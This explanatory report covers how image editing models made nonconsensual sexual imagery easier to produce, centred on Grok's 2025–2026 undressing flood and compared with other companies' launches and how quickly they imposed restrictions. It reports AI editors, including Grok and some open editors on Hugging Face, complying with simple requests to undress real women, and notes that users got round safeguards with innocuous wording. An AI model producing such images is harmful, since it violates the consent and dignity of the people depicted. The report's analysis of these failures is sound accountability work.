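# Image generation and editing launches and the delay before controls on nonconsensual sexual imagery

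## What is nonconsensual sexual imagery, and how does an image editor make it easier to produce?

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude, sexual or intimate pictures of an identifiable person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes fakes as well as private photographs that a former partner leaks. Making a convincing fake used to take some skill with photo software. An image editing model makes it easier because the user only has to supply a photograph and a one-sentence instruction, and the model returns the altered picture.

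Several AI companies have released such models to the public and tightened the rules on sexual misuse afterwards. The best-known case began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X sent Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, a flood of requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that within days the images outnumbered the collections of sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) on other websites. Restrictions followed in January 2026. The length of the delay depends on the definitions used and the date from which it is measured.

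### NCII, sexualised images and CSAM

Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, cite a count of 31 different terms for NCII across eight platforms. X's own policy, they note, still refers to pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, which fits hidden-camera pictures better than software-generated ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses NCII for both real and synthetic pictures, which is the useful sense when discussing image editors. The words "makes or shares" also matter because the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes publication, and Harlan and colleagues object that it does not cover creation.

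"Sexualised image" is a broader category. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which gives the most quoted count, includes any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. The group did not see the instructions or the source photographs, so it could not tell whether the people shown had agreed or whether the original photographs were already sexualised.

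Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors. Most countries ban making or possessing it, and many of them also ban synthetic versions. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom treats AI-generated sexualised images of children as CSAM, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

These examples show how the three terms overlap and differ. A leaked bedroom photograph of an adult woman is NCII and a sexualised image, but not CSAM. A photorealistic picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit is only a sexualised image, and nobody has been wronged. A synthetic sexual picture of a child who doesn't exist is CSAM under the British approach, but it can't be NCII because it shows no identifiable person. A fake nude of a real pupil, made from a school photograph, is NCII, CSAM and a sexualised image.

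So a count of sexualised images doesn't show how many are NCII unless we know who consented. It can also miss harmful images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, argues that laws about "sexually explicit" content miss real harm, and gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which a researcher counting swimwear wouldn't record.

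### How an editor redraws a photograph

Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe one editor, built by the company Black Forest Labs, in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The task is to sample from a conditional distribution

$$p(x \mid y, c)$$

where $y$ is the source photograph, $c$ is the instruction and $x$ is the picture that comes out.

First, an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and can unpack them, turns the photograph into a sequence of tokens. Each token is a short list of numbers that describes a small patch. The sequence can be long. *Latent Fusion* (Dulani, 2026) uses 10,880 tokens for a single large frame. The instruction also becomes tokens, but far fewer. The editor then adds a block of tokens filled with random noise, about as many as the photograph has, which will become the new picture. *RegionE* (2025) explains that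 in editors of this type, the text and photograph tokens stay fixed and serve as control signals, while the noise tokens change at every step.

What the network has learned is how to get from noise to a picture. In training, the developers take an example with a known result $x$, mix that result with random noise $\varepsilon$ in some proportion $t$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and adjust the network $v_\theta$ to make this error small:

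$$\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, y, c) - (\varepsilon - x) \rVert_2^2$$

The term $\varepsilon - x$ is the direction from the finished picture towards pure noise. To produce a picture, the editor starts from pure noise ($t=1$), uses the network to predict this direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until $t=0$. The autoencoder then decodes the tokens into pixels. Black Forest Labs reports that this takes three to five seconds for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

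The network redraws the whole photograph and reproduces most of it, without anyone marking which parts to keep. Older editing tools often used a mask, a region that the user selects for repainting. This network was instead trained on millions of examples, each a source picture, an instruction and a result, and learned that most of the picture usually stays the same and that the instruction describes what changes. Position labels make it easy for the network to find the original content, because the labels for a patch in the source and the patch at the same place in the output have matching coordinates and differ only by a constant offset.

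Image editors have to balance preserving the source photograph against changing it convincingly. *AdaEdit* (2026) describes this trade-off for a related method, which converts the photograph into noise and then generates an image from that noise using a new description. If the editor injects too much of the original, the model can no longer draw convincing new content. Developers compete to keep the background and face faithful while making a believable change, which is what a good editor should do for ordinary users.

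Preserving a person's likeness also makes the tool suitable for abuse. Batifol and colleagues test how well a model does this by comparing face embeddings from before and after an edit. A face embedding is the list of numbers that a face recognition network assigns to a face, and two photographs of the same person get similar lists. The less the edit changes the list, the better the score. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated Grok under Canadian privacy law and found the same aim at xAI. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that Grok Imagine, the model xAI introduced in July 2025, improved on its predecessor particularly in keeping the original person's likeness.

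A photograph of a clothed person does not show the body under the clothes, so the model generates one based on bodies in its training data. The output puts the person's real face on a made-up body, and people who know the person recognise the face. The Commissioner found that such a picture is still personal information about the person shown, however inaccurate it is.

Without a photograph to edit, the same network works from words alone. It may manage to draw a film star, whose face appears many times in its training data, but if given the name of a local schoolteacher, it will draw a stranger. Depicting a private person used to require training a variant of a model on a set of her photographs. People did this often enough that a 2025 study cited by Harlan and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants, 96% of them aimed at women. An editor can depict a private person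 from one photograph, without that training.

Grok's editor might not work by removing noise. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora, the model before Grok Imagine, as autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture token by token, much as a language model predicts text. heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* also contrasts Aurora with noise-based models. The difference doesn't matter to the person in the photograph, because Aurora could also take a user's picture and edit it directly.

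### Who runs Grok

xAI develops Grok, and X Corp. operates X, the former Twitter. Press reports often say that xAI owns X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada is more exact: since 28 March 2025 the two have been sister companies under a common holding company, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the direct parent of that holding company.

The company was called xAI during the events of December 2025 and January 2026, so xAI is the appropriate name when describing them. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* reports that the new name stands for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

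Users can reach Grok's image model through several access points. xAI runs the @Grok account on X, which replies to people in public threads, and also owns the standalone Grok app and website. X Corp. provides Grok on X, a chatbot inside the platform. A change to one access point does not affect the others until someone extends it to them.

### What changes when the editor sits inside a social network

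Nudification tools, systems that people make or use to produce fake nude or near-nude pictures of real people, had a mass market before Grok could edit images. Harlan and colleagues cite over 24 million unique visitors to such services in September 2023. They also cite a 2026 study by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which put total downloads of the nudifying apps it found in app stores at 483 million. But someone who wanted a fake picture had to find the app, often pay for it, save the victim's photograph, upload it, and find a place to post the result.

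On X most of that work disappeared. The photograph was already on the screen; AI Forensics found that 95% of the mentions of @Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. Editing through the account was free until January 2026. AI Forensics also reports that simple, straightforward requests were enough. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" were deliberately getting round the safeguards, but even by the companies' account, these users did it with innocuous-seeming everyday words, which takes little skill.

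The biggest difference is that @Grok publishes the altered picture, while a nudification app gives its user a file and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. @Grok replies in the thread, publicly by default, so the altered picture can appear directly under the original, where the woman it shows and her followers can see it. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) singles out this combination of creation and immediate publication. Conger and colleagues compare @Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. People had to seek out that site to see the videos.

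Accounts of the affair often confuse two features. The "Edit Image" button, which xAI added to pictures on X just before Christmas 2025, sent users to the Grok website, where they could download the edited image or choose to post it. The @Grok account had been able to edit an image and publish the result in one step since about April 2025. The Privacy Commissioner attributes most of the complaints to @Grok but also says the button raised the risk. Automatic publication probably caused more of the harm, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count can't confirm this because it doesn't separate images made with the button from the rest.

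Publishing the images also made this abuse visible to researchers. Pictures from the standalone app stay private unless the user shares a link, so nobody outside xAI can count them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

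### Where a control can sit

Companies can intervene at six points to limit nonconsensual sexual imagery. A developer can filter the training data so that the model learns less about drawing naked bodies. Software can check the instruction before the model runs, check the uploaded photo, for example for signs that the person is a child, and inspect the output before the user sees it. The operator can require a login or a subscription, cap requests or suspend offenders' accounts. The platform where the picture is posted can block or remove it.

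A social network that only hosts pictures has the last two of these six and usually acts after a complaint, while a company that generates pictures can prevent them from being made. AI Forensics relies on this point in its case against X and xAI, which had all six within a single corporate group.

### Four dates for measuring delay

A restriction is any change that removes or limits the capability for some users, places or requests. Delay is the number of days between a stated starting event and a stated restriction. The start can be the launch or the first public report of misuse, and the end can be the first restriction or the effective restriction. A restriction is effective if outside testers find that it works on every access point it is said to cover.

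A company can announce a restriction long before the restriction is effective. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the change applied to the public @Grok account but not to the Grok assistant on X, and that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures of real people the next morning. An effective restriction may also never arrive, in which case the delay can only be given as a minimum, which grows each day. In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner still could not conclude that Grok's safeguards worked.

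The length of the delay depends even more on the chosen start date. If xAI's first restrictions, on 8 January 2026, mark the end, the delay is 11 days counting from 28 December 2025, when the companies say they became aware of the problem, and 15 or 16 days counting from the launch of the "Edit Image" button. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a May 2025 article in the technology publication 404 Media about Grok undressing women in public on X. Counting from that article, the delay is more than seven months.

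All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Time since launch measures how long people were exposed, though "launch" needs a definition when a company releases a model, then an access point, then a button. Time since the first public report measures how long the company took to act once it could have known, which makes it a fairer test of the company's response. The date on which a company says it became aware is the weakest starting point, because it relies on the company's word and rewards companies for not looking. Public reports depend on journalists and victims noticing, so a little-used tool can go unreported for a year, get a fix within a week of the first article, and seem to have been fixed quickly.

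## How quickly were other companies' image tools restricted?

The delay at other companies ranged from a few days to no known restriction. Six launches have enough public record to compare: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2; Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI let anyone download; Microsoft's design tool Designer; the image generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT; the image editor in Google's Gemini chatbot; and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. OpenAI tightened its rules on real people's faces in DALL-E 2 and Sora 2 before any known public report of sexual misuse. There were public reports of sexual misuse of ChatGPT and Gemini, but no restriction with a known date seems to have followed.

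| Launch | Release date | Rule on real people at release | First public report of sexual misuse | First restriction and what prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022, for invited testers | Testers could upload photographs of people who had consented | None known | About 21 June 2022: OpenAI blocked uploads showing faces, citing deceptive content |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022, as a download | The licence made legal and ethical use the user's responsibility; users could switch off the nudity filter | August 2022; misuse began with a copy that leaked before release | 24 November 2022: version 2.0 made sexual images harder to produce, after criticism of earlier versions |
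| Microsoft Designer | A free preview, already open by January 2024 | Microsoft's terms banned nudity and pornography | Late January 2024 | By 29 January 2024: Microsoft strengthened its filters after a press report |
| GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT | 25 March 2025 | OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out | December 2025 | None known |
| Gemini image editing | 2025, with an update late in the year | Google's policy banned sexually explicit content (as of December 2025) | December 2025 | None known |
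| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | OpenAI restricted uploads showing real-looking people; users could lend out their own likeness | October 2025 | 5 October 2025: OpenAI gave users more control over their likeness, after they asked for it |

### DALL-E 2: a block on faces, then a consent rule

An early version of DALL-E 2 let its first users upload photographs with faces in them, and OpenAI then removed the feature for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*. OpenAI had announced the system on 6 April 2022, according to Fortune (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) lists the first users as 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. Vice quoted the email that told testers about the block, which dates from about 21 June, about 76 days after the announcement. The email also said the system would now refuse to draw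 any public figure, whereas before it had refused only political ones. DALL-E 2 nevertheless has a reputation as the cautious launch, and Gizmodo described OpenAI's route to realistic faces as "relatively conservative".

OpenAI gave deception as its reason, and no report of sexual misuse seems to have prompted the block. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, wrote that early users had made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be at most about 450 violations of all kinds. But these users were invited testers who could lose their accounts, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the public would do.

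The block stayed in place when OpenAI invited a million people from its waiting list in July. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) adds that the company had removed the most explicit images from the training data. On 19 September, 90 days after the email, OpenAI lifted the block. Users had asked for the change, and the company mentioned filmmakers, people trying out hairstyles, and a reconstructive surgeon who used the tool to show patients likely results. It also said its filters had become better at catching sexual content. Before the end of the month, anyone could sign up, and users were making more than 2 million images a day.

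OpenAI still told users not to upload pictures of people without their consent. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) noted that it was unclear how the company would enforce this. Software can detect a face in a photograph but can't tell whether the person agreed to the upload. So when OpenAI replaced its block on faces with a consent rule, it gave up a rule it could check and relied on filters to catch the worst results.

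### Stable Diffusion: a restriction that reached only new copies

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. The programmer Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that it differed from DALL-E because the company released the whole model. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it and run it at home.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a classifier, included in the download and on by default, that looked for and removed unwanted content in the output. The same statement told users that they could readily adjust it, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Because the filter ran on the user's computer, Stability AI could not keep it switched on or see what the user made without it. *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, an essay on the blog Waxy.org from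 the week of the release, called the filter "easily disabled".

Before the official launch, people on the forum 4chan and elsewhere were already using a leaked copy to make fake nudes of celebrities, ActuIA reported. Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with the model. The Waxy.org essay includes a ban notice that cites Reddit's rule against nonconsensual intimate media. The bans applied only to Reddit and did not change the model.

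Stability AI introduced its first restriction after 94 days, in version 2.0. Creative Bloq reproduces the company's announcement, dated 24 November. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the new version made it harder to produce sexual images and pictures of celebrities. The company had removed sexual material from the training data, so this time the control was inside the model. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because a model that could make both was likely to lead to disaster.

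Users didn't have to switch to version 2.0, though, and the old files still worked. Artnet News predicted that other developers would soon release versions without the new limits. Version 1.5, an older and lightly filtered model, became the most popular one for generating explicit imagery, according to Stanford researchers cited in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The child-protection charity Thorn wrote a case study of that version for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024). It describes how well-intentioned developers released the model and offenders then used it to produce CSAM.

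Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, until late August 2024, when the New York company Runway took it down. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, but two AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum believed their questions had prompted it. The removal came two years after Stable Diffusion's first release and did not affect copies people already had.

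By then, many derived models were also available. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants and found that people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most of the variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. Users organised to save the files and by July had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

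Today's open image editors raise the same problem without any retraining. On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics tested the highest-ranked image editing apps on Hugging Face by asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of the nine did so, without any attempt to trick them. Two days after WIRED covered the result, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Hugging Face about it. Because these apps run on a hosted service, the host can test them and take them down, which it can't do with a file on someone's laptop.

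Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, bans nonconsensual intimate imagery and sexual content generally, and applies to people who run the company's models on their own machines. The penalty it names is losing access to Stability AI's products and services, which won't stop someone from using a model they have already downloaded.

### Microsoft Designer: a fix within days

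In January 2024, fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page dates the incident to 24 January and reports over 45 million views before the pictures came down. 404 Media traced them to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. The tool was free and still labeled a "preview", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*.

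Microsoft changed the tool after that report, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. By 29 January, SiliconANGLE (2024) had reported stronger filtering of users' text. Microsoft therefore acted within five days of the incident, the fastest response to sexual misuse among the six launches.

Microsoft's services agreement already banned using Designer for nudity or pornography, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* notes. A spokesperson also pointed to a code of conduct that prohibited adult and nonconsensual intimate content. The software that was supposed to enforce these rules had failed.

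Designer used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that ChatGPT rewrote each request before passing it to the model and removed the names of public figures. Because ChatGPT removed the names, a company that put the same model into a different product presumably had to build its own version of this protection.

The change seems to have worked, at least for a while. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that the tool now drew generic women when asked for particular stars. Complaints from abusers are decent evidence, and harder to stage than a press release, but outside testing is needed to show that a restriction is effective. Microsoft said it had investigated and couldn't confirm that the pictures on X came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool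 that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

Few victims can expect such a quick response. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the White House said it was alarmed and that X blocked searches for Swift's name until the following Monday. Designer also accepted only text prompts, which in practice limited this kind of abuse to famous people.

### ChatGPT and Gemini: bikini edits of real women

OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation on 25 March 2025 alongside a safety document, *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). The model could transform a user's picture and return a photorealistic result. It could also draw many public figures from a text request alone. OpenAI chose not to block images of adult public figures, and said it would rely on its existing safeguards for editing uploaded photographs. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, called the policy much more permissive than DALL-E's.

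In The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, Joanne Jang, who oversaw the behaviour of OpenAI's models, defends the change by arguing that AI lab employees shouldn't be the arbiters of what others may create. Public figures could opt out. This is sensible for politicians who dislike satire and have staff to send the request, but it does little for a woman who doesn't know that a stranger has uploaded her photograph.

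In December 2025, days before the flood of Grok images on X, WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that Reddit users were trading advice on how to make Gemini and ChatGPT do this. In one thread, a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. Most of the fakes appeared to have been made without the women's consent. WIRED's reporters produced similar images with both chatbots using simple requests, according to a summary of the article on the legal website Legal Service India.

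Drecksler (2025), in *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis*, reports that recent updates, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, made the edits more realistic. For ChatGPT, about nine months passed between the March launch and the first prominent report, though people may have misused it during that time.

The companies relied on their existing policies, which Drecksler notes prohibited sexually explicit content and changing people's likenesses without their consent. The ban on explicit content fits the complaint poorly, since a woman in a bikini isn't sexually explicit by most definitions. The harm comes from the lack of consent, which, as with DALL-E 2, software can't determine from a photograph. Reddit banned one of the forums involved for breaking its sitewide rules, acting faster than either developer is known to have.

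OpenAI has since described its checks in more detail. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, which covers the April 2026 version, lists classifiers that check requests before generation, others that check uploaded pictures, and a final check on the result before the user sees it. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for its successor, adds wider monitoring and several sets of tests for the highest-risk categories involving minors. These measures may well have closed the gap that WIRED found, but OpenAI doesn't tie any of them to a date or to that report, so they don't show when the delay ended.

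### Sora 2: consent as a setting

OpenAI was stricter with video from the start. When it released the first Sora in December 2024, it limited the tool to adults and restricted uploads of faces, according to the *Sora System Card*. It released Sora 2 with a social app on 30 September 2025. For that version, it restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

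Sora 2 offered another way to put a real person in a video. Users could create a "cameo", a reusable likeness of themselves, and choose who could use it. DALL-E 2's consent rule relied on the uploader's word, whereas a cameo required the person shown to take part, which in effect gave OpenAI a way to check for consent.

OpenAI began adding restrictions on 5 October, five days after launching Sora 2, when it let people limit how others could use their cameos. It did so in response to users who wanted to share their likeness but keep some control over it. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reproduces the announcement. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 rules after actors call AI recreations "exploitation"*, reported that OpenAI had tightened the rules further by 21 October, after Hollywood studios and actors' unions objected to videos of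 famous people, living and dead.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* quotes one of the site's editors, who had raised the risks with OpenAI at a briefing before the launch and complained that the company made changes only after a public backlash. The complaint is reasonable about famous people, whose likenesses Sora 2 could reproduce without a cameo, but a little unfair overall, because OpenAI limited uploads from the first day.

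None of this was about sex, and the earliest prominent report of sexual misuse came later in October, from the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who had let anyone use her cameo. A stranger had used it to make a video of her pregnant and posted it on a profile full of similar videos of other women, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubted that any classifier could recognise every fetish and called the problem intractable.

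He's probably right about classifiers, because such a video may contain nothing that looks sexual to a stranger. The case also shows a limit of the cameo, since Notopoulos had agreed to let people use her face, but not in this way. By March 2026, OpenAI's published safeguards for Sora covered likeness protection, video labelling, reporting tools and filters for harmful content, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

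### Do the launches fit three patterns?

These cases can be sorted into three patterns. Some companies restrict first and loosen later, some release a model openly and lose control of the copies, and some release a permissive tool and restrict it after complaints.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion openly. It changed its next model in 94 days but could not recall copies of the previous one, so the delay for those copies has no end date.

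From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI generally restricted its image tools first and loosened the rules later. The launch of DALL-E 2 fits this pattern less well, because the first testers could upload faces before OpenAI blocked such uploads and later allowed them again. The general public, however, started with the strict version. OpenAI then loosened its rules for still images in September 2022 and again in March 2025. It justified the first change by citing better filters and the second mainly by appealing to users' freedom.

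Microsoft's Designer looks like the clearest example of a permissive tool being restricted after complaints, and the timing fits. But it was permissive only in what the software allowed, because Microsoft's written rules were strict all along. Sora 2 fits this pattern only in part and also resembles the cautious launches, because OpenAI restricted uploads from the start and tightened other controls under pressure. ChatGPT and Gemini were also permissive and then drew complaints, but either no restriction followed or its date isn't public.

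Whether the company still ran the model on its own servers and who complained both seem to explain the speed of the response better than the pattern does. Microsoft ran its model itself, while Stability AI did not run the copies people had downloaded. Microsoft acted within days for one of the most famous women in the world, and OpenAI acted within three weeks for Hollywood, but the women in the Reddit threads got no dated response from either developer. With only six cases, this is a guess, and differences between the tools could account for some of the variation in speed.

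### Launches that left no record

Well-known failures are over-represented in any list like this one, because journalists report on tools that produce sexual images of a pop star but rarely on tools that refuse. A launch without incident leaves a policy page and perhaps a safety document, but no misuse report and emergency fix between which to measure a delay. DALL-E 2 is a partial exception because OpenAI published its own early numbers. These six launches therefore can't show how often image tools fail or how long the delay typically is.

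An image tool may have no incident on record because its safeguards held, because few people used it, or because the victims never found out. AI Forensics tested ordinary, highly ranked image editors on Hugging Face, and most failed on the first request.

An average delay would mislead in the other direction, making companies look faster than they are, because it can only include tools that were eventually restricted. It would exclude ChatGPT and Gemini while including Microsoft's five days.

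A fairer sample would put the same request to every tool on a list compiled without regard to scandal. AI Forensics did this on a small scale with the editors that Hugging Face ranked highest, and seven of the nine failed. That result doesn't depend on which tools made the news, but it comes from a single website and one request per tool.

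## What did xAI release, with what rules, and why?

xAI added image tools to Grok in six steps over sixteen months. The step that did most to make the abuse public, editing by the @Grok account, came about eight months before the flood of images. The dates and access points below come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

| Date | What xAI added | Access points |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Pictures from a text request, drawn by Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs | Grok on X |
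| December 2024 | Aurora, xAI's own image model | Grok on X and standalone Grok |
| March 2025 | Pictures from a text request, posted as public replies | @Grok |
| About April 2025 | Edits of existing pictures, posted as public replies | @Grok |
| July 2025 | Grok Imagine, which replaced Aurora and kept faces closer to the original | All three |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button on pictures on X, including other people's | A button on X that opened the Grok website |

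Only paying X subscribers could use the first tool. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that it lacked most of the guardrails that had become standard in the industry. Fortune (2024) described this hands-off approach as central to the product's appeal, and reported that users were happily making pictures of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix and Mickey Mouse driving a Tesla. Users were therefore making sexualised images of a real woman in the first days, although those of Harris were arguably political satire.

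Aurora gave xAI control of the model as well as its filters. With Flux, another company had chosen the training data, and xAI could control only the filters.

Sources differ slightly on when Grok Imagine launched. The Commissioner puts it in July 2025, but the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX, gives 4 August. xAI may have released it in stages, because Mashable (2025) found that it was at first available only in the phone apps, to subscribers to two paid plans. Baltimore says it was free for everyone from about 7 August. Grok Imagine could also turn a still picture into a short video with sound, and it had a "spicy" setting for sexual content.

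Musk announced image and video editing on Christmas Eve, according to a summary of The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). An edit button appeared on other people's photographs as users scrolled, which mainly made editing easier to find.

The lawsuits make this sequence less clear. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's claim that image generation and editing reached all users in December 2025. Baltimore says the abuse "exploded" after xAI released Grok 4.1 in mid-November, and that this release improved image editing. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company's safety document for that release, describes a model with more natural conversation and does not mention image editing. Baltimore may have confused a new language model with a new image model.

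### Warnings before December 2025

The 404 Media article on undressing requests appeared in May 2025, about a month after @Grok became able to edit pictures. According to the City of Baltimore, Glamour published a journalist's account on 12 June of how an X user had got Grok to make a sexualised image of her from a photograph she had posted. The same abuse spread in December, with strangers asking Grok to sexualise ordinary photographs. xAI introduced its first restrictions on 8 January 2026, 210 days after the Glamour article.

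Baltimore cites a report published in The Verge on 5 August 2025, within days of the "spicy" setting's release. The reporter chose that setting and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Mashable tested the tool at about the same time and found that it lacked the usual guardrails against deepfakes and sexual content. xAI had not replied to Mashable's request for comment by the time of publication.

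In September, Business Insider reported on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) relays the findings that the company had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into Grok, and that twelve workers said they saw large amounts of explicit material during training, including users' requests for AI-generated CSAM.

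None of these reports measured how common the misuse was. The workers' accounts are harder to dismiss than the Glamour case or the Swift videos, because they suggest that people inside xAI knew what some users would ask for, and they came three months before xAI added an edit button to everyone's pictures. A company could blame the Glamour case on one nasty user and the Swift videos on a fault in one setting.

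### The written rules

xAI's rules for users in December 2025 dated from 2 January of that year. xAI's acceptable use policy let people use the service as they saw fit, provided they acted safely, obeyed the law and tried to "be a good human". It banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", the sexualisation of children, and violations of privacy.

Like Google's and OpenAI's bans on explicit content, xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses didn't clearly cover bikini pictures, which were the most popular requests. Its ban on violating privacy arguably did, but users would have had to infer that. A later version of the policy, published under the SpaceXSI name, removes the doubt by prohibiting users from "undressing or nudifying real persons".

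Baltimore's complaint also quotes rules under which the spicy setting wouldn't accept photographs of real people. These rules come from a website outside xAI's domain, so they are poor evidence of what the company promised.

X had separate rules for anything posted on the platform, which banned intimate pictures made or shared without the consent of the person shown. In written testimony to a US Senate committee in January 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, gave the example of a person's face digitally placed on someone else's nude body.

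These rules should have applied to Grok's public replies. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". If so, xAI, as the account holder, broke X's rules when @Grok posted a fake nude.

### What the system prompt told Grok to refuse

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. Virginia's lawsuit quotes xAI's published prompt material, which told Grok to "assume good intent". *Safety Instructions*, from the GitHub user pre63, is a longer, unofficial copy for Grok 4, and its wording matches what Virginia quotes. It was last active on 9 December 2025, two weeks before the edit button appeared.

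Under the rules in the copy, Grok should refuse only when a request shows "clear intent" to take part in a listed activity. The list's twelve entries include cyberattacks, illegal drugs and weapons of mass destruction. Three are about children, including one on CSAM that extends to fictional depictions. None mentions nonconsensual sexual pictures of adults.

Other instructions encourage compliance. Grok is to treat users as adults, avoid moralising and add no content policies of its own. It may write fictional adult sexual content without restriction. It is also advised to assume good intent, and one of the two examples given is that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

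A request for Grok to show a colleague in transparent underwear isn't on the list, so the test of clear intent doesn't apply. Grok might still lean toward refusing, but its instructions discourage it from inventing a rule. If it follows this prompt, it should comply unless its training or a separate filter stops it.

Sexual requests about children are on the list, so the prompt does tell Grok to refuse them, but it can be hard to know who is a child. People often call adult women "girls", and refusing whenever the word appears would annoy many users who meant no harm. Not assuming that "girl" means a child is reasonable in conversation but risky when editing a stranger's photograph, because a wrong guess can harm the person in the picture.

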